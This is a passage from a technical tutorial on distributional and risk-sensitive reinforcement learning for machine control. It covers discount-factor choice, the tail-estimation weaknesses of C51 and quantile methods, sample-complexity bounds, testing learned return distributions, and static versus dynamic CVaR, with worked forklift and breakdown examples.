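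A machine under constant noise never settles at its set point, so stability needs a weaker definition. In *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) use recurrence, which means that the state keeps returning to a given region. They borrow the example of a robot walking on randomly rough ground, which will eventually fall but until then keeps returning to certain postures. They prove that for any bounded set of starting states and any probability below 1, a large enough γ ensures that the state reaches the region within a fixed time with at least that probability. How large γ must be depends on the set of starting states, so a γ that works for small disturbances may not work for large ones. The noise level and the controller's distance from optimality limit how small the region can be. The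 result holds despite small modelling errors, but it applies to controllers that minimise mean cost and does not directly cover those that minimise CVaR.

### What the distribution adds in linear-quadratic control

In LQR, the mean cost depends on the noise only through its mean and covariance. *Policy Evaluation in Distributional LQR* (2023) derived a formula for the whole distribution of the discounted cost under a linear controller, and used an approximation of it to search for controllers with a low CVaR of cost. In an extended version of that paper, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared normal, uniform and two-peaked noise with the same variance. All three lead to the same optimal controller and mean cost, but the two-peaked noise gives a cost distribution with several peaks.

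*Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR* (Teng, Wang and Gao, 2026) reports the variance of the total cost in a model of data-centre cooling with γ = 0.8. The variance was about 500 for uniform noise and 2,800 for Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values. The controller and noise covariance were the same in both cases, so the mean cost was too. An engineer who fits only the covariance of the disturbances therefore cannot determine the tail of the cost distribution.

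The return distribution can also conceal instability. For the scalar plant at γ = 0.7, starting from x = 0 with noise of variance 1, their formula for normal noise gives a mean cost of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.36 for the controller that lets the deviation grow by 10% per step. Both figures are higher for the stable controller designed for γ = 0.9, at 0.54 and 0.49. Minimising the variance alone gives a closed-loop factor of about 1.08, which is still unstable. No amount of aversion to variance makes this controller stable, because the variance has an even shorter horizon than the mean.

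Teng and colleagues deal with this by adding a barrier term to the objective that goes to infinity as the loop approaches instability. In their vehicle-steering example, a small weight on variance cut the variance from about 630 to 220, and weights above 2 brought little further benefit. Increasing the weight also made large sideways deviations less likely, but large heading errors were rarest at a moderate weight. A designer should therefore check physical limits separately from the return.

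### The case for a lower discount factor

A lower γ makes learning easier in several ways, the first of which is speed. Each full sweep of the Bellman update multiplies the largest error in the estimated means by at most γ, so reducing that error 100-fold takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999.

Sampled returns are also less noisy at a lower discount factor. Suppose two actions differ only in their effect on the next reward, and every reward has independent noise of equal variance. The noise in later rewards carries no information about which action is better, but it adds to the variance of the return, which grows as 1/(1−γ²). Detecting the same difference therefore takes about 95 times as many runs at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.9.

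With little data, a lower γ also acts as regularisation, making the result less sensitive to chance variation in the sample. De Brusse and colleagues mention limited data as a reason to keep γ small. For the machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks down, a log of 1,000 steps could easily contain either one breakdown or two, so the estimated chance of breakdown per step could be 0.1% or 0.2%. This difference changes the estimated mean return by 0.9% at γ = 0.9, 8% at γ = 0.99 and 33% at γ = 0.999.

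For safety, this last argument can also count against a low γ, since the estimate at γ = 0.9 is steady only because it nearly ignores breakdowns. Regularisation is a good reason to lower γ when the long-range predictions are mostly noise, but a poor one when the risk measure is meant to account for a rare, late event. A reasonable compromise is to train with a shorter T at first, lengthen it in stages, and judge every candidate controller at the T that the hazard requires.

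### Episode time limits

Training usually consists of episodes with a time limit, after which the simulator resets. If an episode ends in a crash, there are no further rewards to predict, so the learning target is the final reward alone. If it ends only because it reached the time limit, the process could have continued, so the target should still include the discounted return distribution of the last state reached.

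Treating a time limit as a true ending can make a learner report risk where there is none. Suppose a machine always earns 1 per second, T is 5 s and episodes last 20 s. Its true return is 5 from every state. If the learner makes this mistake and does not observe the clock, its sampled returns range from 0 to nearly 5. The worst 10% come from the last two seconds of each episode and average 0.88, so the learner reports a 10% CVaR of 0.88 instead of 5. With running costs in place of rewards, the same mistake is dangerous because the learner leaves out costs after the time limit and so underestimates the total.

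If the task really ends at a fixed time, as a shift does, the time remaining belongs in the state. A fixed ending also keeps the undiscounted return finite, so γ can be 1.

Episodes must also be long enough for the hazard to occur. If a motor takes 60 seconds to overheat and every episode starts with a cold motor and ends after 20 seconds, the tail of the learned return distribution will not include overheating at any value of γ.

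### A procedure for choosing γ

1. List the ways the machine can do harm, and estimate the longest delay D between a bad action and the damage, in seconds.
2. Decide what fraction w of its weight the harm must keep over that delay, and set T to at least D/log(1/w). A harm that follows after 20 seconds and must keep half its weight needs T ≈ 29 s. The worn-seal example shows how sharply a decision can depend on this weight. If no reduction is acceptable, as with injuries, use a separate undiscounted limit.
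3. Choose the control interval, calculate γ = exp(−Δt/T), and multiply running rewards by Δt. For T = 29 s at 10 Hz, γ is 0.9966.
4. Check stability. For a nearly linear machine, calculate the closed-loop eigenvalues. Otherwise, run simulations lasting many times T and plot the physical state, not the return. If the state drifts away, raise γ or the weight on deviations, or add a barrier.
5. Set the episode length to several times T and longer than D, and make sure that the code distinguishes time limits from real endings.
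6. Train, using a shorter T for the early stages if necessary. The number of samples that the tail needs is a separate question, which the next section takes up.
7. Repeat the evaluation with T halved and doubled. If the preferred controller changes, the choice of T is a safety decision and somebody should sign it off as one.

| γ may be too low | γ may be too high |
|---|---|
| The controller puts off cheap precautions at every risk level | Tail estimates differ widely between training runs |
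| The discounted return looks good while undiscounted failures accumulate | Estimated returns are still moving when training ends |
| The state drifts slowly away from its set point | One or two extra failures in the data change the policy |
| Behaviour gets worse after an increase in the control rate | Learning improves markedly with a shorter T |

Nearly equal scores for all actions can come from a high γ or from a very short control interval. One can tell these causes apart by holding each action for several steps while keeping T fixed. If the scores separate, the control interval is at least part of the problem.

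## Learning the distribution and checking its tail

Observing a complete return takes several effective horizons, so most controllers learn from single steps instead. This works because the return from a state is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. The distributional Bellman operator applies this rule to whole distributions. Computers cannot store arbitrary distributions, so an algorithm must approximate them, and the choice of approximation determines how much of the tail is preserved.

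### An update on a fixed grid

The learner that Bellemare and colleagues built has the name C51 because it describes each return distribution by 51 probabilities, one for each of 51 fixed returns between −10 and 10. These grid points are 0.4 apart, and a neural network outputs the probabilities for every action. With γ = 0.9, one update works like this:

1. Take a recorded transition, here one with a reward of 1.
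2. Find the network's current prediction for the next state and the action the controller would choose there. Suppose it is a return of 8 with probability 0.9 and −5.2 with probability 0.1.
3. Multiply the returns by γ, which shrinks them to 7.2 and −4.68.
4. Add the reward, which shifts them to 8.2 and −3.68.
5. Project the result onto the grid by sharing each probability between the two nearest grid points, with the larger share going to the nearer one. The return 8.2 is halfway between 8.0 and 8.4, so each receives 0.45. The return −3.68 is between −4.0 and −3.6, which receive 0.02 and 0.08.
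6. Move the prediction for the original state and action a little way towards this target.

When every state has its own table entry, the last step replaces the old prediction with a weighted average of that prediction and the target (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019, *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*). A network instead takes a gradient step that reduces the cross-entropy −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ, where m is the target and p is the prediction. Each target reflects only one possible next state, but over many updates the average of the targets weights each next state by how often it occurs.

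C51 moves any return beyond the ends of its grid to the nearest end, which is dangerous when the penalty for failure is large. At full speed, the forklift has a 5% chance of a −100 penalty at the corner. C51 clips this penalty to −10, so one step earlier it is worth −9 instead of −90. The learner then estimates a mean return of 8.1 (the true mean is 4.05) and a 25% CVaR of 5.2 (the true value is −10.8). A controller that maximises 25% CVaR would therefore choose full speed over the safe option, which returns 4.05. The bottom of the grid has to reach the worst physically possible return, including the per-step penalties over a whole effective horizon.

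The grid can also make a certain return look risky. Suppose a machine is certain to receive a reward of 100 in 50 steps and nothing before then. With γ = 0.99, its return is exactly 60.5. On a grid of 51 points from 0 to 100, each of the 50 projections spreads the probability a little further, so the learned distribution has a standard deviation of 5.4 and a 10% CVaR of about 51. With 501 points, the standard deviation is at most 0.7. Bellemare and colleagues saw this kind of blurring in Atari games, where the predicted distributions were often close to normal even though the games are deterministic.

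### Quantiles and their loss

The Wasserstein distance, in its simplest form, is the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions. Bellemare and colleagues show that minimising it fails when a network learns from sampled transitions, even though it seems a natural training objective. In the forklift example, suppose the network predicts that the load tips with probability q. The distance from this prediction to a single observed outcome is 100(1−q) if the load tips and 100q if it does not. With tipping in 5% of runs, the average distance is 5(1−q) + 95q, which is smallest at q = 0, so the network would learn to predict that loads never tip.

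QR-DQN, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this problem by learning N quantiles directly. It fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, whereas C51 does the reverse. The i-th output θᵢ estimates the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i−1)/(2N), and the N outputs have equal weight. For an error u, the difference between a target and an estimate, the loss is

ρ_τ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (τ−1)u if u < 0

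and the network minimises its sum over all pairs of an estimate θᵢ and a target r + γθ′ⱼ, where θ′ⱼ is the j-th quantile predicted for the next state. A target above the estimate pulls it up with force τ, and a target below pushes it down with force 1−τ. The forces balance when a fraction τ of the targets lies below.

For example, the predictions for the next state's quantiles at levels of 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% might be −50, 6, 8 and 10. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the targets are −44, 6.4, 8.2 and 10. If the current estimate of the lowest quantile is −20, the three targets above it each contribute +0.125 to the update, and the one below contributes −0.875. The average is −0.125, so the estimate falls, and it settles at −44 if the targets stay the same.

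Most implementations smooth the sharp corner of this loss at zero, using a curve for errors smaller than a threshold, usually 1. If rewards are so small that nearly all errors fall below the threshold, the outputs are expectiles rather than quantiles. Expectiles depend on the size of errors as well as their sign. An auditor should compare the threshold with the scale of the rewards before reading the lowest output as a quantile.

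### How a small hazard can vanish

With 32 equally weighted quantiles, the lowest is at a level of 1/64, or 1.6%. It represents the worst 3.1% of outcomes, so a 1% CVaR depends on this one estimate. Even an exact estimate of that quantile would make the CVaR too optimistic. For a normal distribution, the 1.6% quantile is 2.15 standard deviations below the mean, while the 1% CVaR is 2.67 below.

One-step updates make this much worse. At γ = 0.99, the machine that earns 1 per step and has a 0.1% chance per step of breaking down permanently has a true mean return of 91 and a 10% CVaR of 38. If all 32 quantile estimates are 100, the return of a machine that never breaks down, then the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 with probability 99.9% and 1 with probability 0.1%. The lowest of the 32 quantiles is at the 1.6% level, so all of them are 100 for this target and the update changes nothing. Exact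 updates converge to these values from any starting point. The learner's estimate of the 10% CVaR is therefore 100, even though the machine has a 9.5% chance of breaking down within 100 steps.

With N quantiles, the learned distribution misses the hazard whenever its probability per update is below 1/(2N). QR-DQN's original 200 quantiles would also miss it, and more than 500 are needed here. Raising the control rate tenfold divides the hazard's probability per step by ten, so a faster controller can miss a breakdown that a slower one predicted. Bellemare's lecture slides, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, list "ignores distribution tails" as a drawback of quantiles. According to the same slides, expectiles handle tails better but need extra machinery and have less settled convergence theory.

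There are two simple remedies. One is to use a grid, because projecting onto it moves probability but never discards it. The other is to use multi-step targets, which add up n observed rewards before relying on a prediction. With n = 100, 9.5% of targets include a breakdown, a share well above the lowest quantile level.

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues, 2024) compared quantiles with the grid method on small simulated problems. Quantiles were generally more accurate at low discount factors with few outputs, because they can move to wherever the returns lie, and they did particularly well in nearly deterministic environments. The grid method was generally faster, and more accurate at high discount factors or with many grid points. These experiments measured error over the whole distribution, so they provide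 little evidence about accuracy in a 1% tail.

### Implicit quantile networks and continuous actions

An implicit quantile network, also from Dabney and colleagues in 2018, takes the level τ as an input and outputs the quantile at that level. Training draws random levels for both the estimate and the target and uses the same loss as QR-DQN. After training, a designer can compute any quantile and estimate CVaR at level α by averaging the outputs for levels drawn uniformly between 0 and α.

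Sampling levels at random removes the fixed lowest level, but the network is still rarely trained on the tail. With eight random levels per update, a common setting, only 8% of updates include a level below 1%, and 0.8% include one below 0.1%. Between those updates, the network's output in the far tail is mostly an extrapolation from milder outcomes. The basic design also doesn't force the quantiles to stay in order, so the predicted 1% quantile can be higher than the 5% quantile. Frequent crossings in the lower tail are a sign that the network has not learned that part of the distribution.

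All these methods choose an action by comparing the scores of every possible action, which is impossible when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Actor-critic methods use two networks. The critic learns the return distribution for a given state and action, using any of the updates above. The actor outputs an action, and training adjusts the actor in the direction that most improves the critic's score. D4PG, from 2018, combines such an actor with a C51-style grid critic and multi-step targets. Later designs use quantile critics.

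If the score is the 10% CVaR from 32 quantiles, the actor follows the gradient of only about three quantile estimates. It can therefore drift towards actions for which those estimates are too optimistic, which tend to be actions with little data. A common precaution is to train two critics and use the lower score. This helps when their errors differ, but both critics will miss a failure that is absent from the data.

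### Where the discount factor enters

Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, each exact update multiplies the Wasserstein distance between any two predictions by at most γ. Rowland and colleagues use the Cramér distance, which is based on squared gaps between cumulative probabilities. The factor is then √γ, so the same proportional reduction takes up to twice as many sweeps. At γ = 0.99, a 100-fold reduction takes up to 917 sweeps instead of 459.

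This guarantee does not cover errors in the probabilities themselves. If one prediction puts all its probability on a return of 0 and another puts it all on a return of 1, discounting brings the two returns closer together, but the predictions still disagree completely about which return will occur. A learner with a small Wasserstein error can therefore still have the wrong probability of crossing a particular threshold.

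The guarantee also fails while the controller is improving its policy. In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, one action always returns 0 and another returns a small bonus plus either 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the learner slightly misjudges the bonus and prefers the certain action, its prediction one step earlier changes from an even gamble to a certain 0. The forklift's two speeds have equal mean returns, so a tiny error could likewise determine whether the −90 appears in the predicted tail. Anyone relying on a tail estimate should first freeze the policy and then relearn the distribution.

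If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so a grid with a fixed number of points becomes coarser as γ rises. The error bounds of Rowland and colleagues imply that about 100/(1−γ) points are enough to keep the Wasserstein error below 10% of the range of returns. That is about 1,000 points at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer points are often enough.

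A bootstrapped target contains the learner's own prediction for the next state, so it passes on γ times the error in that prediction. If each projection or fitting step adds an error e, the total can reach e/(1−γ). The error in CVaR at level α can be up to 1/α times the Wasserstein error, since the whole error could be in the tail. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per update can become a Wasserstein error of 1 in the distribution, and an error of 10 in the 10% CVaR and 100 in the 1% CVaR.

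Multi-step targets reduce this bias because only a fraction γⁿ of the prediction error enters the target. At γ = 0.99, that fraction is 99% for n = 1 and 37% for n = 100. But multi-step targets are noisier, and they depend on the policy that produced the recorded steps, which may be an older one.

### Too few failures in the data

Estimating a failure probability to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 independent runs if the probability is 5% and 96,000 if it is 0.1%. The rarity of failures also makes training difficult. If 0.1% of the transitions in a log are failures, 77% of random batches of 256 transitions contain none.

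One solution is to sample failures more often than they occur and correct for this with weights. If failures make up half of each batch instead of 0.1%, each one needs a weight of 0.002 and every other transition a weight of 1.998. Without the weights, the learner will predict that half of all transitions end in failure. Replay schemes that favour surprising transitions cause a similar distortion unless they correct for it.

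A simulator lets a team choose how often rare events occur. If a dangerous gust occurs in 0.1% of real runs, the team can simulate one in half of all runs, which produces 500 times as many gusts in the same number of runs. It can then reweight the results to match the real frequency. These runs show how the controller behaves in a gust, but the team still needs weather records to estimate how often gusts occur.

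To estimate the tail beyond the data, statisticians often fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the losses above a high threshold. Under this distribution, the probability that a loss above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. Suppose the worst 5% of runs lose more than 20, and σ = 10. The predicted average loss in the worst 0.1% of runs is 69 if ξ is close to 0, 107 if ξ = 0.2 and 194 if ξ = 0.4. With 500 losses above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.05, which is tolerable. With 50, it is about 0.17, and it is hard to tell from the data which of the three predictions is right.

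Extrapolation also assumes that the extreme losses come from the same process as the moderate ones. Data on how much a load wobbles, for example, can't be used to estimate the loss when the load falls on someone. The fitted tail can also extend too far. If the loss at each step is at most R, the discounted loss cannot exceed R/(1−γ), but a fitted curve with ξ ≥ 0 has no upper limit.

Some risk objectives cannot be learned reliably from any amount of data. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* proves this for the worst possible return. The proof compares a machine that never fails with one that succeeds with probability p at each attempt. The second machine produces N successes in a row with probability pᴺ, and its data are then identical to the first machine's. For p = 0.999, an algorithm needs at least about 2,300 samples to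 be right about each machine with 95% confidence, and this number grows without limit as p approaches 1. A designer who wants protection against the worst case must therefore limit it through engineering, for instance with a speed limiter.

### Exploration for CVaR

A learner that maximises CVaR can stop choosing a good action too early. After five tries, a single bad return makes up the entire worst 20% of the sample, and the learner may never try the action often enough to correct its estimate.

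Keramati and colleagues use optimism to deal with this. They lower the estimated cumulative probabilities by c/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state. This moves probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one, which makes rarely tried actions look attractive. The size of the shift comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, under which the cumulative distribution of n independent samples is, with probability 1−δ, within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one everywhere. For problems with very many states, they estimate n with a density model.

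In simulations of machine replacement, type 1 diabetes and HIV treatment, the method found good CVaR policies substantially faster than simpler exploration strategies did. The proofs of convergence and optimism cover only a fixed policy in a finite problem.

This exploration could take many trials on a real machine. By the DKW formula with δ = 5%, the shift removes all of the worst 10% of outcomes until the learner has tried an action about 184 times, and all of the worst 1% until it has tried the action about 18,400 times. Keramati and colleagues recommend their approach for outcomes that are undesirable but not catastrophic, so for a forklift that can injure someone, this exploration should be done in a simulator.

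A learner that has only a log of past operation should instead be pessimistic about actions with few recorded examples. In *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) subtract a penalty from the value of each action. The penalty shrinks as the log contains more examples of that action. An action that never appears in the log receives a penalty of 1/(1−γ), the largest possible return, so the learner has no reason to choose it.

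### How many samples theory asks for

The sharpest theoretical results assume a finite number of states, rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that can start from any state and action. The table gives the number of samples per state-action pair sufficient for an error of at most ε, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. "Recursive" means the risk measure is applied again at every step.

| What the learner estimates | Sufficient samples | Growth from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 |
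|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 1/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 1,000 times |
| Return distribution of a fixed policy, in Wasserstein distance | 1/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 1,000 times |
| Recursive CVaR at level α | 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴α²) | 10,000 times |
| Recursive entropic risk, β = 0.1 | e^(β/(1−γ))/(ε²(1−γ)²β²) | 810,000 times |

Returns also grow tenfold between these two discount factors. If the acceptable error grows in proportion, every factor in the last column is divided by 100. None of the formulas gives an actual number of runs, because the constants are unknown or very conservative.

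The bound in the second row improves on *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which needed a number of samples proportional to 1/(1−γ)⁴. Rowland and colleagues reduced the power to 3, which matches a proven minimum, and concluded that learning the distribution is essentially no harder than learning the mean. That conclusion holds for the error averaged over all quantiles. To guarantee an error of ε in CVaR through this bound, the distribution must be accurate to αε, which takes 100 times as many samples for α = 10% and 10,000 times as many for α = 1%. Errors in cumulative probabilities matter more for a failure threshold, and for these the bound from Zhang and colleagues grows with the fourth power of the horizon and requires extra assumptions.

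Ordinary learners cannot choose which state they start from. *Statistical Efficiency of Distributional Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) analyses step-by-step updates like those of C51. Its bound for a learner that sees one random state at a time has an extra factor of 1/μ, where μ is the probability of the rarest state. If the forklift is on a wet ramp in one step out of 10,000, that factor is 10,000.

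For recursive CVaR, two lower bounds on the number of samples each match part of the figure in the table. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* proves one that grows as 1/((1−γ)²α²), so the dependence on 1/α² is unavoidable. It also cites an earlier one that grows as (1−γα)/((1−γ)⁴α), which matches the fourth power of the horizon for any fixed α below 1. Neither bound contains both factors in full, so a gap remains between them and the table's figure when α is small and the horizon is long.

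For entropic risk, by contrast, the required sample size grows exponentially with the horizon. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, gave the first bounds for the recursive, discounted case. Their method's sample-size bound had a factor of e^(2|β|/(1−γ)), and they proved that no method can avoid a factor of e^(|β|/(1−γ)) in the worst case. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (October 2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, closed the gap between these two factors with a finer analysis of the same algorithm. This lowered the factor in the method's bound from about 485 million to 22,000 at β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.999 it is still about 10⁴³.

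Entropic risk can give the worst return e^(β/(1−γ)) times the weight of the best. When the exponent is 10, this ratio is about 22,000, so an outcome with a probability of one in 22,000 can dominate the objective, and a learner needs about 22,000 samples to see it once. The exponent is β times the largest possible return, so a team that raises γ can keep the exponent from growing by lowering β in proportion, but this reduces aversion to a loss of a given size.

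Exponential growth occurs even without discounting or recursion, so neither is its cause. In *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, Liang and Luo (2024) studied distributional learners that apply entropic risk to the undiscounted total of an H-step run. Their bound on the learners' cumulative shortfall from the best policy grows with e^(|β|H), and they prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable for positive β, which in their notation means risk seeking. For learning from a fixed log, Bahrami and colleagues prove the same exponential dependence, multiplied by a factor for how poorly the log covers the situations the best policy would meet.

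### Randomness in the world and the learner's uncertainty

More data reduces the learner's uncertainty about the return distribution but does not narrow the distribution itself. Suppose 10 loads tip in 200 full-speed runs. The estimated tipping chance is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4% to 9.0%. The 10% CVaR is −40.5 at the 5% estimate, but −15 at the lower end of the interval and −80 at the upper end, so the estimate of −40.5 is very uncertain.

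Rowland and colleagues describe the full representation of uncertainty as a distribution over return distributions. A practical approximation is to train several learners on different random resamples of the same data. The spread within each prediction reflects randomness in the world, and the differences between predictions reflect the learner's uncertainty. Merging the predictions into one wide distribution loses this distinction, so it is no longer possible to tell whether more testing would help. Agreement between the predictions is weak evidence when no resample contains a failure, because every learner will then predict no risk.

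The predicted spread of returns can come from more than randomness in the environment. In the game Pong, C51 predicted two possible returns because the screen did not show exactly when a point would count. For a robot that grasps objects using camera images, Bellemare's slides list noisy actuators, the dynamics of the environment, limited sensors, approximation error in the network and changes in the policy during training as sources of the spread. Better sensors or longer training would remove some of this spread.

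Learners trained in the same simulator can agree closely and all be wrong if the simulator has the wrong structure, for example if it treats the load as rigid when the real load is a tank of liquid. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) distinguish doubt about whether a model has the right structure from random disturbances and unknown parameters within it.

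### Testing a learned distribution

1. **Start with a known answer.** Train the learner on the breakdown machine above, at γ = 0.99, and see whether it reports a mean near 91 and a 10% CVaR near 38. This takes minutes and exposes grids that are too narrow, quantiles that miss small hazards and errors in the handling of time limits.

2. **Freeze the policy and collect fresh runs.** Record the predicted distribution at the start of each run, then calculate the discounted return that the run actually earns. Each run should last at least 4.6 effective horizons, after which less than 1% of the total weight remains. Use one return per run, because returns from neighbouring steps share most of their rewards and are not independent.

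3. **Compare quantiles with counts.** In 1,000 runs, about 50 returns should fall below the predicted 5% quantile, and a count between 37 and 63 is consistent with a correct prediction. For the 1% quantile the expected count is 10, with a range of about 4 to 16. For the 0.1% quantile it is 1, and the test has almost no power. If many returns are identical, as with the forklift, the level should lie between the fraction of returns strictly below the quantile and the fraction at or below it.

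4. **Check severity.** A quantile can be right while the losses beyond it are far too mild, so compare the average of the worst 10% of returns with the predicted CVaR. This is a noisy comparison. Even if the forklift's predicted CVaR of −40.5 is exactly right, the figure from 1,000 runs could easily be anywhere from −28 to −53.

5. **Repeat the comparison for each operating condition.** Suppose loads tip in 3% of runs on dry floors and 23% on wet ones, and a tenth of the runs are on wet floors. A learner that predicts 5% everywhere passes the overall test and is badly wrong on wet floors.

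6. **Count failures without discounting.** At γ = 0.98, the late failure of the worn seal changes the return by only 1.8. A learner that has missed this failure completely can still pass every test of its discounted predictions. Record each failure with its time and its physical consequence, and report the number per run or per operating hour.

7. **Work out what a clean record supports.** If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which takes roughly 3/p runs.

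| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs if none fail, or about 4,740 if one does. At the same confidence, showing that failures occur less than once per 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, or 300 hours on each of 100 machines. The runs must be independent and take place under conditions like those of real use. They must also all use the same controller, so if a team retrains it after a failure, the count restarts at zero.

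## Choosing actions that serve the intended risk objective

A controller can predict the return distribution of every action accurately and still choose badly. Choosing the action with the highest mean return at each step maximises the mean return of the whole run, but choosing by CVaR at each step may not maximise the CVaR of the whole run. The designer therefore has to decide whether the risk measure applies to the whole run or afresh at each step, and then use a method that optimises the chosen objective.

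### Static and dynamic risk

*Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) uses the example of a journey to compare the two. Traffic is normal with probability 0.9, and the trip then takes 10 minutes. The roads are busy with probability 0.1, and the trip then takes between 20 and 80 minutes, with all times in that range equally likely. The traveller learns the state of the traffic just before leaving, and cares about the average of the worst half of travel times.

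Static risk applies the measure once, to the whole journey. The worst half of trips consists of the 10% on busy roads, which average 50 minutes, and another 40% that take 10 minutes, so the static risk is (0.1 × 50 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 18 minutes.

Dynamic risk applies the measure at each stage, working backwards. At departure, the worst half of trips averages 10 minutes if traffic is normal and 65 if it is busy. Applying the measure again to these two numbers gives (0.1 × 65 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 21 minutes. The nested figure is higher because the measure gives extra weight to busy traffic and then again to the worst trips on busy roads.

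Static risk is much easier to interpret than dynamic risk. An operator can check a static 10% CVaR by recording 1,000 shifts and averaging the worst 100, but there is no such simple way to check a nested CVaR from the records. Dynamic risk has the advantage of being time-consistent, which means that the plan that is best at the start is still best, by the same criterion, at every later step. Osogami proves that dynamic programming finds this plan over a finite horizon if the risk measure used at each step meets three conditions. If one cost is never lower than another, its risk must not be lower either; adding a known amount to the cost must add the same amount to the risk; and doubling the cost must double the risk. CVaR meets all three. Entropic risk fails the doubling condition, but this matters only when there is discounting.

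Nesting can make a controller extremely cautious about ordinary noise. Suppose rewards are independent and normal with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and γ = 0.99. The static 10% CVaR of the return is 87.6, because good and bad steps largely cancel out. The nested version replaces each reward with its 10% CVaR of −0.755, which adds up to −75.5, so a controller that maximises it would switch the machine off. If the noise comes from a continuous disturbance, running the controller 100 times as fast makes the nested penalty ten times as large, so a risk level tuned at one control rate does not carry over to another.

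Nesting can be less cautious for rare hazards. The machine that earns 1 per step, with a 0.1% chance per step of breaking down permanently, has a static 10% CVaR of 38 at γ = 0.99. Nesting at the same level can make a breakdown at most ten times as likely at each step, so the nested CVaR is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) also gives examples where the nested CVaR is lower than the static one and others where it is higher.

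Another approach applies a utility function to each step's reward rather than to their sum. Osogami shows a limitation of this approach with two payment plans. The first costs $1,000 today. The second has a 4.75% chance of costing $1,000 a day for 20 days, starting today, and otherwise costs nothing. Because every payment is the same size, any such function rates the second plan as at most 20 × 0.0475 = 0.95 times as bad as the first. Yet without discounting, the 10% CVaR of total cost is $9,500 for the second plan and $1,000 for the first. Reshaping individual rewards therefore cannot make a controller averse to many small losses that occur together, as they do when a fault persists.

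### Taking the best CVaR at every step

Many distributional controllers choose, at each step, the action whose return from that point on has the highest CVaR. Dabney and colleagues used this rule with implicit quantile networks, and Keramati and colleagues also used it. Lim and Malik proved that this rule can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor dynamic CVaR, even when the optimal policy depends only on the current state.

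In a version of their counterexample, a forklift is delivering an urgent pallet. The first dock is free with probability 70%, in which case the delivery earns 100. If the dock is blocked, the forklift can take the pallet back for a guaranteed 5 or try a second dock, which earns 100 with probability 70% and otherwise nothing. There is no discounting, and α is 20%.

At the blocked dock, trying the second dock fails 30% of the time, so its 20% CVaR is 0. Under the rule, the forklift therefore takes the pallet back, which gives the whole run a static CVaR of 5. Always trying the second dock fails in only 9% of runs, so its static CVaR is (0.09 × 0 + 0.11 × 100)/0.20 = 55. The forklift would therefore abandon the plan that was best at the start if it recalculated its 20% CVaR at the blocked dock.

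The same rule can also miss the best policy for dynamic CVaR, and how risk-averse its choices are depends on when the decision comes up. Suppose the forklift must decide at the start whether to take a certain 5 or commit to trying both docks. The rule now compares 5 with 55 and commits. But the nested CVaR of committing is 0, since the second attempt alone has a CVaR of 0 and 30% of runs reach it, so taking the 5 is better under a nested objective.

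Lim and Malik propose a repair that sets a target at the start and judges later actions by how far they are likely to fall short of it:

1. Take the first action with the highest CVaR, and set the target s to the α-quantile of its return.
2. After each reward r, change the target to (s − r)/γ.
3. Take the action with the smallest expected shortfall, E[max(s − G, 0)].

The target for the two docks is 100, and it stays at 100 after the first dock turns out to be blocked. Taking the pallet back would leave a shortfall of 95, while trying again would leave an average shortfall of 30, so the forklift tries again.

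The network still stores only one return distribution per state and action, whatever the target. This is enough if there is a unique best policy and it doesn't depend on past rewards. Even then, Lim and Malik prove only that the correct distributions can be a fixed point of the update, under a further condition on the targets. They leave open whether learning reaches it. In their tests on stock options, using prices from ten companies, the repaired method had a higher CVaR than the step-by-step rule, especially at low α. In a comparison on the Atari game Asterix that used three training runs, the step-by-step rule had a lower 25% CVaR than a risk-neutral learner, although it was meant to improve that measure.

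### Carrying a stock of past rewards

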